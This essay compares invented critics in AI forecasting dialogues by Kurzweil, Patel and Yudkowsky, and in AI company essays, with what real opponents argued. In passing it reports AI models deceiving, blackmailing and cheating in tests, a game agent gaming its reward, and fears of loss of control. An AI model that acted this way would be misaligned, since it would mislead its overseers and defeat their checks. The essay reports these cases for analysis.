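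In questions 32 to 37, the questioner presses Kurzweil harder, this time about self-replicating nanotechnology, but the exchange ends worse. Kurzweil first says that the danger is a couple of decades away. When pressed, he offers ethical standards to prevent accidents. Asked about terrorists, he proposes an immune system of good nanobots (robots the size of blood cells) and adds that strong AI (human-level AI) will eventually provide a complete defence. When the questioner asks what will protect us from a pathological AI, Kurzweil says it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI".

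The questioner asks what happens if the more intelligent AI is unfriendly too, and compares the problem to the story in which the universe rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on. Kurzweil replies that, historically, the more intelligent civilisation prevails, and that he discusses a strategy in chapter 8. By that reasoning, an unfriendly AI would win if it were more intelligent than its rivals. His reply supports a better objection, but the questioner doesn't raise it, agrees to read the book, and changes the subject to rabbits in Australia.

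The questioner does well on the source test, because real people held most of these objections. In question 30, for instance, the questioner suggests that maybe we shouldn't go down this road, and Joy had proposed much the same. But the objections vary in strength. "Isn't nature optimal?" (question 26) is easy to answer, since few biologists think it is.

The dialogue covers critics' objections poorly. A text from 2005 can't be expected to answer economists writing in 2024, but people have feared losing their jobs to machines since the Luddites, and the questioner never mentions this. The questioner also never asks whether a machine could be conscious, although philosophers had been arguing with Kurzweil about that for years. On the reply test, the questioner follows up a respectable nine times, and Kurzweil admits a fact behind the question in at least five answers, but he never changes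 a date or withdraws a claim.

### What a real critic got out of him

The recognition test requires a real critic for comparison. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, attacked the views of Kurzweil and like-minded thinkers in his 2000 essay "One Half a Manifesto". Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, quotes Lanier more than a dozen times and answers him point by point, so readers can compare Lanier's objections with those Kurzweil scripted for his invented critics.

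Lanier worried that new technologies might give the rich opportunities that nobody else could have, a possibility he called "terrifying". In question 44, the scripted questioner asks whether the Singularity will create "the ultimate 'digital divide'" through unequal access to radical life extension and superintelligent computers. This is recognisably the same objection. The questioner's version is more specific than Kurzweil's one-sentence summary of Lanier, but it doesn't convey Lanier's alarm.

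Kurzweil also gives both of them the same answer, that prices fall so quickly that such technologies become almost free. He adds for the questioner that a technology now takes about a decade to go from expensive and bad to cheap and good. He says that ten years from now it will take five years, and twenty years from now only two or three.

The questioner could have answered those figures with Kurzweil's own claim, in answer 22, that non-biological intelligence doubles in capability every year. At that rate, someone who gets it ten years before everyone else will be about a thousand times ahead (2^10 = 1,024), and even a three-year lead means an eightfold advantage. People that far ahead might not let the others catch up. The questioner asks about war instead, which shows that a scripted objector can pass the recognition test and still fail the reply test in the next line.

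Lanier made a stronger objection about software, arguing that computers were getting faster while programs stayed unwieldy and easily broken. Kurzweil disputed much of this, but admitted that the productivity of software development doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over thirty years, that is a 32-fold gain compared with a billion-fold one. He thought the gap would not be an obstacle because researchers could learn the methods of intelligence by studying the brain. The scripted questioner asks only how we will recreate the algorithms of human intelligence, and is told about brain scanning but not about the gap.

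Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He explained that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, and that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limit. In answer 12, Kurzweil tells the questioner that the book has more than forty graphs, but the questioner does not ask how he chose the points on them. Even Jolly, a mostly admiring reviewer, noticed that several of the graphs could equally well show the lower half of an S-curve.

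Kurzweil's real critics were not always fair to him either. He complained that Lanier had him predicting the Singularity a quarter of the way into the century, when he expected it around 2040 or 2050. His reply to Lanier was not entirely fair, because he attributed some of Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism", the short-sightedness of people absorbed in today's difficulties. The doubts could be correct even if that was their source.

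Lanier's influence is visible in the 2005 book. In its ninth chapter, "Response to Critics", Kurzweil answers fourteen criticisms in nearly sixty pages. The first five subheadings under "The Criticism from Software" follow the order of his reply to Lanier. Other headings cover the rich-poor divide and "lock-in", Lanier's term for how an established system makes change difficult. The scripted questioner clearly raises only three of the fourteen as objections: limits to growth, the rich-poor divide and government opposition.

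Readers have disagreed about how Kurzweil treats his opponents. Fourmilab's Walker thought the chapter treated opposing views with respect. But when Kurzweil gave a talk on his critics at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) complained that he was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and answering common misconceptions instead of the smartest critics. The chapter includes stronger criticisms than these misconceptions. One starts from the proof that no Turing machine (an idealised computer) can solve certain problems. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints another, which holds that copying a personality would require capturing its precise quantum state. Kurzweil answers that his quantum state had changed since before he wrote the sentence, and that a copy of the earlier one would still pass for him. The reporter recognised most of the talk from the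 book, so Kurzweil had probably chosen the easier parts for a friendly audience.

### Searle writes his own part

The philosopher John Searle was the best-known critic of the idea that a computer could have a mind. In his Chinese Room argument, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but nobody there does. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

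In April 1999 Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked "a distorted caricature" of the book. According to Searle, Kurzweil often cited Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, as evidence of the computer's superior intelligence. Kurzweil said he had done the opposite and used Deep Blue to compare how people and machines play chess. Jolly describes that part of the book the same way, so Kurzweil was probably right, but Searle's Chinese Room argument doesn't depend on that point.

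In *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), Searle and other critics wrote their own chapters, and Kurzweil wrote replies. This is close to what Hume proposed to Elliot, although Kurzweil had the advantage of answering last.

Because Searle wrote his own chapter, readers could assess his objection without relying on Kurzweil's account of it. ImperialViolet's *Jon Searle* (2002), a blog commentary, calls the chapter rubbish and disputes passages quoted from it. The blogger had deliberately avoided Kurzweil's reply. A reader of the 2005 dialogues cannot assess Ned Ludd's objections this way, because Kurzweil wrote them as well as the replies. Even a reader who skips the replies gets only Kurzweil's idea of the objection.

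In his endorsement, printed in Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, Joy notes that his views differ from Kurzweil's on "the balance of promise and peril" and calls the book an invitation to further dialogue. A critic who felt badly misrepresented would probably not have endorsed the book, but publishers leave complaints out of their lists of praise, so the endorsement is weak evidence that Kurzweil represented Joy fairly.

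### Were the forecasts right?

Whether Kurzweil's forecasts were accurate is a separate question from whether he represented his critics fairly. He told Science Friday that he made his most famous forecast in 1999, when he predicted that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can. This seems much less far-fetched after a year in which AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. He was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected models of the brain to play a central part, but in *The Singularity is Nearer* he attributes the recent advances to neural networks with many layers, which became practical when computing was cheap enough.

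His other forecasts have had mixed results. In 2011, Walker reviewed twelve that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, including that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. He judged that only the spread of wireless connections was arguably on its way. In the question-and-answer text, Kurzweil expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and overcome most major diseases, which it has not done.

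According to the same text, the power of information technology for a given price doubles about every year. Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. If that increase took eighteen years, computing power per dollar doubled about every sixteen months. That is very fast, but doubling every year would have produced an increase of about 262,000 times.

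The accuracy of Kurzweil's forecasts doesn't affect how fairly he wrote the questioner. Some forecasts failed, but that doesn't show that question 13 was a poor objection when he wrote it. Question 37 still lacks an answer even though other forecasts succeeded, and people will need one more urgently if human-level AI arrives by 2029.

### Cassandra

Kurzweil ends *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) with a chapter called "Dialogue with Cassandra", which takes up at most six pages (287–292) after about twenty on perils. In Greek myth, Cassandra correctly prophesied the fall of Troy, but Apollo had made sure that nobody would believe her. The name is therefore generous to a critic. It would also suit Kurzweil himself if he feels that too few people have listened to his forecasts.

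The preceding chapter, "Peril", discusses loss of control in a more informed way than the 2005 questioner did. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, Kurzweil separates deliberate misuse of AI from two kinds of misalignment. In outer misalignment, programmers' instructions don't match what they want. In inner misalignment, the AI learns undesirable ways of reaching its goal. Researchers who worry about AI make the same distinction, which is far more precise than "a pathological AI".

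The Cato reviewer still noted that Kurzweil does not consider that an advanced AI might itself start a nuclear war, and worried that he fails to recognise that governments may use AI to watch and censor their own people. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, complains more broadly that the book neglects ethical, social and existential dilemmas. That seems too strong, since the book has a chapter on how the technologies Kurzweil promotes could kill everyone, but the Cato reviewer's point about governments supports the complaint about social dilemmas.

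In his introduction, Kurzweil recalls that many critics of the 2005 book thought his timeline too optimistic or the Singularity impossible, and writes that progress has continued to accelerate "in defiance of the doubters". Such critics existed, and on AI itself he has largely been more accurate than they were. But Joy was also a critic, and he wanted to give up some research because he feared it would succeed.

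## Do other forecasters' invented critics match real opponents?

Kurzweil had already made up his mind when he wrote his questioner's lines, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was undecided when he wrote *Will scaling work?* in December 2023. Patel invented two characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, to think through both sides of whether developers could reach AGI by scaling, which means training language models with more data and more computing power. An author with real doubts has less reason to favor one side, so this dialogue gives the invented critic about as good a chance as any in writing on AI.

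### Patel's Believer and Skeptic

The Skeptic first argues that developers will run out of high-quality text within a year. He estimates that training an AI able to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 arithmetic operations, about a billion times more than the largest models of 2023, and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. Developers might get around the shortage with synthetic data, which models produce themselves, but he argues that a new piece of reasoning has no score, unlike a game of Go that a program plays against itself. He adds that searching through possible thoughts would take far more computing power than searching through moves in Go.

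The Believer replies that a model needn't judge reasoning perfectly, as long as it judges better than it reasons. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, developers can use reinforcement learning to reward that success and keep training until it succeeds ten times, and then ninety. He also quotes a real person, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told Patel that data would probably not be an obstacle but said he shouldn't go into the details. The Skeptic answers that the confidence of people with a financial interest in scaling can't replace evidence. He adds that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning does more than bring out abilities the model already had. He has the last word on data, arguing that if 20,000 years' worth of human input has produced only mediocre reasoning, two billion years' worth might not be enough either.

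They turn next to benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. The Believer points out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. The Skeptic objects that this performance consists of predicting the next word, and that the popular benchmarks mostly test memory. One question he picked at random was who was president when Bill Clinton was born. He trusts two harder tests, François Chollet's ARC and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real software. GPT-4 had solved 1.7% of SWE-bench and Claude 2 had solved 4.8%. He adds that a model may know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer without knowing who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The Believer speaks last this time, asking why a hard limit should lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning, and saying that scaling GPT-4 up another 10,000 times would cost less than 1%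 of world GDP.

The last exchange is about whether models understand anything. The Believer argues that training looks for the most efficient way to compress its data, and that the most efficient compression of a physics textbook is the physics. The Skeptic replies that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing it made him no more intelligent. If training did the compressing, the result is little evidence of whether the model could do the same. The Skeptic has the better argument here, but the Believer gets the last word in the main debate and never answers it. He says that steam engines worked for a century before anyone had a full theory of them, and tells the Skeptic to look at the line on the graph.

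Most of the Skeptic's arguments can be traced to real sources. His view of intelligence is close to Chollet's, and the Tom Cruise example comes from published experiments on the "reversal curse". But Patel gives real believers more prominence than real sceptics. He quotes Amodei, and credits him and two others with foreseeing what scaling would do. The only real sceptic Patel names is the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom he cites in a footnote for two complaints about AI that GPT-4 seemed to have overcome. Pinker, Chollet and Gary Marcus are not among the nine people Patel thanks for comments and discussion.

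Patel then drops the characters and gives his own view. He puts a 70% chance on scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, leading to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance on the Skeptic being right. He writes that one could explain GPT-4's success by saying that it only looks answers up in a sort of table, but that no sceptic predicted this. That is a little unfair to Marcus, who had been making a similar argument since the 1990s.

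He also asked readers what he had missed. One replied that nobody can judge how well a model generalises without knowing its training data, which the big companies refuse to reveal. The reader recommended a parody paper in which a tiny model beat all the large ones on their benchmarks because its author had trained it on the test questions. The Skeptic had complained about memorisation but never asked to see the training data.

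### How the two sides' claims fared

The Skeptic was wrong that a shortage of data would probably stop progress. Much as the Believer had sketched, developers rewarded models for successful attempts at school mathematics and simple programming problems, then extended the method to other subjects. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls that models could barely solve any problems in a high-school contest in 2024. In autumn 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Its developers needed far fewer than 10^35 operations. No human had solved the problem, so it is also hard to maintain that training merely brought out an existing ability.

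Each character was half right about what makes models better. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on progress in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The Skeptic had said that a new design was extremely unlikely to make up for a lack of data. But the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at producing synthetic data, which the Believer had expected to work.

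AI now does well even on ARC's harder successors, so the benchmark the Skeptic trusted now counts against his view. The reader's objection about leaked answers remained plausible for longer. Patel recalls that when AI began to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, one could still suspect that a similar solution was already in the literature. Leaked answers are a poor explanation of the Millennium Prize result, because nobody had published a solution for the model to memorise.

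The Skeptic's remark about Go has held up best. AI has advanced fastest where someone can check the answer. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel's views did not move steadily towards the Believer's. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*. That December, in *What are we scaling?*, Patel (2025) said he was confused by people who expected AGI very soon but also wanted to scale up reinforcement learning. He argued that companies would not need to build environments to teach models to use Excel and web browsers if AI were about to learn on the job as people do. On 13 November 2026, he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers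 within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel attributes the change to AI's progress on problems with checkable answers and to three months of debating people. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works. An AI that improves such methods would speed up the arrival of its successors. The Believer had already made this argument in 2023, when he imagined millions of copies of "GPT-8" improving the code for GPT-9. The dialogue's invented critic, the Skeptic, did not challenge the argument, which eventually convinced Patel.

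Real critics responded within days, and on 24 November Patel answered several of them by name while his colleague Max Farrens read out their words. A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI, because Jim did and was seeing nothing like what Patel described. Invented critics rarely question the author's experience this way. Patel replied that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, and that his claim was about AI research in particular.

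Cindy Wu made a better objection on X. Before an AI can improve its score on a measure, someone has to define the measure so that the AI can't game it, and she thought this was most of the work of making AGI. Her objection extends the Skeptic's point about Go. Patel listed several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and argued that a general improvement would show up on many of them at once. This partly answers Wu, because many measures are harder to game than one. Although Farrens had helped write the original essay, he then pressed Patel on a point the Skeptic had missed, saying he still didn't understand where the training data would come from. Patel brought up the study with Han in reply.

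### Yudkowsky writes his opponents' lines

Pessimists write invented critics too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would need from comparisons with biology, such as the size of the human brain and the work evolution did to produce it. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

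Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI sooner and thought the method worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a character with his first name argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec, a character called OpenPhil, and a fool named Humbali. Yudkowsky says that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. In his view, only the first can be graphed, and the others can't be derived from biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

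Yudkowsky is unusually open about what he made up. He labels some speakers "Imaginary" and gives them many pages of argument. He also includes a one-sentence reply from an "Actual" Ray Kurzweil, whom he had questioned after a talk in about 2004. Yudkowsky asked why progress in computer chips should stay on the same curve once AIs were doing the research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would keep it on the curve. Yudkowsky was unconvinced, but thanked him and sat down.

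At one point OpenPhil claims that its model fits the history of AI very well, and Eliezer asks how. Yudkowsky prints "<Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here.>" in place of an answer, and Eliezer then says he isn't convinced by this argument. Joking about the gap is more honest than making up a weak answer, but the dialogue still leaves out OpenPhil's evidence on the point that would do most to support its method.

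Writing OpenPhil's part changed Yudkowsky's position. Eliezer has said that OpenPhil's date is too late and that its imagined way of building AGI probably wouldn't work. OpenPhil objects that he can't use both criticisms. If the method would work, the computing power it needs is an upper limit, since people may find a method that needs less, and AGI will probably come earlier than the estimate. If the method wouldn't work, that figure is not an upper limit, and it doesn't show whether AGI will come earlier or later. Eliezer admits there is "some justice to that, now that I've come to write out" the exchange. He then separates his view into two claims, that the method tells us very little and that he has other reasons to expect AGI sooner. Patel's Believer never concedes as much.

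Humbali is a much poorer opponent. He keeps asking "What if you're wrong?" and insists that anyone who is unsure should move towards his own estimate. When he suggests that an AI might have to simulate every neurotransmitter in the brain, a "Modern person" interrupts to ask whether anyone would really argue like this. Moravec and Eliezer shout that people would. Yudkowsky wrote all four parts, so their agreement isn't evidence that people do, and a single quotation would have been more convincing. At the end OpenPhil asks whether it is supposed to argue like Humbali, and Eliezer says "Good heavens, no!" He had recently met one person who reasoned somewhat like that. One commenter thought that much of the dialogue's force came from condescending to a deliberately stupid character. Another defended the condescension because it showed how Yudkowsky thinks.

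The scripted Moravec may be the most misleading of the three, because he is named after a real person. He says his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicts strong AI in about 2010, and Eliezer spends the opening scene attacking that date. Commenters who checked the book found that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer with enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer with the same power by 2030. One of them quoted a line from page 68, "Human equivalence in 40 years," which would mean 2028. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, but the quoted line is from 1988. If the commenters are right, Eliezer refuted a forecast that Moravec never made, and Moravec's actual forecast looks good today.

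### Karnofsky's reply

Mandeville had answered Berkeley in print, and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky within a month. He filled about half of his reply with quotations, because he was often surprised by how people he respected mischaracterised the work they criticised. He made five main corrections:

| What the dialogue suggests | Karnofsky's correction |
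|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy assumes that developers will build AGI with today's deep learning. | Cotra's argument doesn't need this. By the time one route is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. |
| The report exists to produce a date. | It is one tool for thinking about dates. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who used the report had medians of 15 years or less. |
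| The report says 30 years because forecasters always say 30 years. | Past forecasts fit this "law" only loosely. |
| Open Philanthropy thinks Moravec was obviously too early. | He found Moravec's forecast impressive. |
| Open Philanthropy presents the report as "Very Serious". | Cotra published it as a draft for comment, in several Google Docs. |

The correction about deep learning matters most. The scripted OpenPhil says the method that will create AGI has in all probability already arrived, but Cotra had written a section on what would happen if AGI came by a different path, so the character fails the recognition test on a central point. OpenPhil does ask whether the estimate is at least a soft upper limit, which was the argument Karnofsky cared about most. Karnofsky acknowledged that passage but disagreed with Eliezer's answer. Yudkowsky thought a scaled-up version of the GPT design would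 probably not reach human intelligence, while Karnofsky thought something fairly close to it probably would.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Karnofsky had missed the main point. One argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence so differently that we can infer very little about the computation one needs from the computation the other needs. Karnofsky answered that the computation evolution used can still set an upper limit despite this difference, since researchers can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Another defender objected that the estimate for evolution, about 10^43 operations, was so large that he couldn't see how to connect it to any date.

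The defenders had some success with the smaller complaints. One commenter fitted a line to past forecasts and agreed that it didn't support the 30-year law. When he left out predictions later than 2100, the line fit tolerably and the median forecast was 25 years away. On the Google Docs drafts, *Biological Anchors* points out that the report was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding, which might make it "kind of formal".

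Each side has since proved partly right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that the report was right about scaling and that events mostly supported its assumptions where others had challenged them, but he no longer considers its headline date in the 2050s plausible. Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI earlier, but probably wrong about deep learning. He suspected that the exact GPT design would level off at about the performance expected of GPT-4. Developers have since changed the design and the training, so nobody has tested that guess exactly, but they got much further without abandoning deep learning.

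### What real opponents brought out

Real opponents can correct each other's mistakes but don't always change each other's minds. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published an experiment with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The worried participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed.

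| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

After the discussion, the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their estimates closer. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow a gap of nearly twenty percentage points by about one.

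When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics had put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%. Both of their answers make sense if they doubted mainly that disaster would come so soon or be so complete. Few authors would invent a sceptic who gave both answers, and one who had only the figure for 2100 would probably have written someone who thought AI was harmless.

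In 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had called AI a normal technology, seemed to be their natural opponents. Later that year authors from both sides published a joint statement. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI would probably master most existing benchmarks soon, that it might still fail at mundane tasks, and that nobody had solved how to align AI with human intentions.

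A scripted dialogue would more likely have had one side defend the word "normal" and the other attack it. The statement showed that the word mattered much less than whether strong AGI was near. It did not settle that question, and both sides could keep making quite different forecasts.

Patel had expected a debate when he recorded Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, released on 27 November 2026. He says in his introduction that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge, that society needed a plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising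 China if it might need a global treaty.

Erdil traced most of the disagreement to one idea, the software-only singularity. Even if the supply of chips and outside data stayed roughly fixed, better AI might find ways to use those chips more efficiently, which would produce still better AI, until ten years of progress took six months. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in this, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. They also disagreed about whether the fairly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is much evidence about the way far more powerful ones will treat people.

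A scripted dialogue can hide the writer's mistakes about an opponent's view, because the opponent isn't there to correct them. Patel made such a mistake in an interview with Kokotajlo, whom he had interviewed before. He introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo began his first answer by denying it. Kokotajlo thought that people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially, but not that everyone would probably be dead by then.

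Patel mentions no change in either man's estimate in his summary. Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil seems to have shortened his timeline since his 2025 conversation with Matthew Barnett, when he thought rapid economic growth from AI was about 35 years away. But full automation and rapid growth are different questions, and there is no evidence that an opponent persuaded him. Both guests also took very capable AI far more seriously than a critic like Marcus does, so even a host who lets his guests speak for themselves can leave out a side through his choice of guests.

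Yudkowsky's scripted opponents never have to work out how much they disagree with him, but a real opponent did in August 2026, when Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who works on ways to supervise AI, for 90 minutes at a conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky suggested that they begin by stating beliefs the other might reject, and show how far they disagreed by how high they held a hand. He said he thought aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving held up a hand, said "Or sorry, here", and moved it to show strong disagreement.

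Steven Pinker, the sceptic in Patel's footnote, turned down a public debate with Scott Alexander in 2026 because he considered such events confrontational rather than truth-seeking. He wrote an open letter instead and invited Alexander to respond. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that live debates were bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one as a legal alternative to a duel, because he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonourable. Neither man began inclined to change his mind, but their letters let readers see each man's case in his own words.

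## How do AI companies present objections to their own plans?

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander knew who they were answering, whereas the leaders of AI companies more often answer "skeptics" or "some people". These leaders also have more to lose than a podcaster or blogger, because an objection that convinces the public could bring new laws or drive away customers.

Five texts show how AI companies present objections to their own plans. The sample is small and hand-picked, and four of the texts come from Anthropic, so it can't show how common any practice is in the industry.

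*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. Amodei expected this to take five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought such AI might come as early as 2026. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the later essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

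*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a much shorter and more optimistic forecast. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) is the published version of a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at a conference in Berkeley. The fifth text is the opening of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have.

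| Text | Main objections | Does it name a holder? | Does it give the best version? | What does it leave standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Data, experiments and institutions will limit progress; people will lose meaning and income | Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias, for the first | Mostly | How people will earn a living |
| Amodei, 2026 | AI will stay obedient; AI will inevitably seek power; AI adds little to bioweapons; workers will adapt; development should stop | Yann LeCun and Bill Joy | Yes on bioweapons, no on stopping | Doubts about terrorists' motives and about jobs that need a human touch |
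| Altman, 2025 | Jobs will disappear; AI uses too much energy and water; AI may be misaligned | No | No | Alignment, as a problem still to solve |
| Clark, 2025 | AGI is impossible; AI is just a tool; the public is anxious | No | No | His own fear that alignment may fail |
| Askell and colleagues, 2026 (opening) | A safety company should not build dangerous technology; judgment is less predictable than rules | No | Only on rules | The costs of relying on judgment |

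### Names in the footnotes

When Amodei names an opponent, he usually does it in a footnote. In his 2024 essay, he rejects the view that a superhuman AI would add little because real-world data and social obstacles would limit it. He admits that this "might seem like a strawman position", but says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias had raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully held it. Yglesias had a chance to object to the wording because he read a draft, and he suggested a point about medicine that Amodei used.

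The 2026 essay contains at least fifteen objections, and Amodei attributes two of them to named people. One is Bill Joy, a critic of Kurzweil and a writer Amodei admires but finds too pessimistic. The other is the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. Amodei describes the view that AI cannot turn on people because developers will train it to obey and because it has no more source of murderous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. In a footnote, he says this is not a straw man because his "understanding" is that LeCun holds this view.

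That account of LeCun's view is only half right. He does think that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, but his *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that designers hard-wire a machine's basic drives, which is different from training a language model to obey. Amodei replies that AI models have deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. This is good evidence against relying on today's training, but not against a design that today's models don't use.

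The 2026 essay is a warning, so most of its objectors doubt that AI is dangerous, while those in the 2024 essay doubt that AI will do much good. Together they cover a fairly wide range of critics, but someone who reads only one essay could easily mistake its objectors for the whole opposition. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought that Amodei was writing for people who know the basics but haven't thought about them much. Such readers are the least likely to notice that some critics are missing.

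### Clark's pessimists

Clark divided opinion about AI into two camps. "Technology pessimists think AGI is impossible," he said, while technology optimists expect that people can build it, that it is confusing and powerful, and that it might arrive soon.

A few scholars fit the first description. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no mathematical model can capture human intelligence well enough for a computer to reproduce it. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is computationally intractable.

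The best-known critics of AI optimism don't fit a division into two camps. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to improve, and Chollet's complaint that OpenAI had delayed AGI makes sense only if AGI is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares would even count as technology optimists, since they fear that companies will build superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years belongs to neither camp.

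On the most charitable reading, Clark used a simple contrast to define his terms, so that he could call himself an optimist about the pace of AI and also say that he was "deeply afraid". But he had already attributed a motive to people who disagreed with him. He compared AI to a shape in a dark bedroom that turns out to be a real creature, and said that many people "desperately want to believe" it is only a pile of clothes. He added that some of them were spending tremendous amounts of money to convince the public that AI is just a tool, but he named none of them. Six months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people can and should keep control of AI, as they have of other technologies. They gave reasons for that view, and calling it wishful doesn't answer those reasons.

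Clark concedes a great deal elsewhere in the speech, nearly all of it to people who fear AI. He says that success in aligning AI isn't certain and that companies can't quite get it to behave appropriately even today. He recalls a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and set its boat on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He says language models present the same problem. He also asks AI researchers to spend less time pressing their views on people and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders, because the rest of the world deserves a vote. These are large concessions for a company's co-founder, but Clark concedes almost nothing to people who doubt that AI will keep improving, since he sees no technical obstacles ahead.

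In the published version, Clark begins with a question an audience member asked in the discussion afterwards, about whether his argument depends on AI being truly self-aware. He answers that it doesn't, because when an AI acts as if it knows what it is, something complicated is happening inside it, whatever the explanation. A persistent questioner could have pointed to a later passage, where he says that AI is increasingly self-aware and will "therefore" come to think about how it wants to be designed. That step seems to depend on some kind of self-awareness.

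### Strong and weak versions

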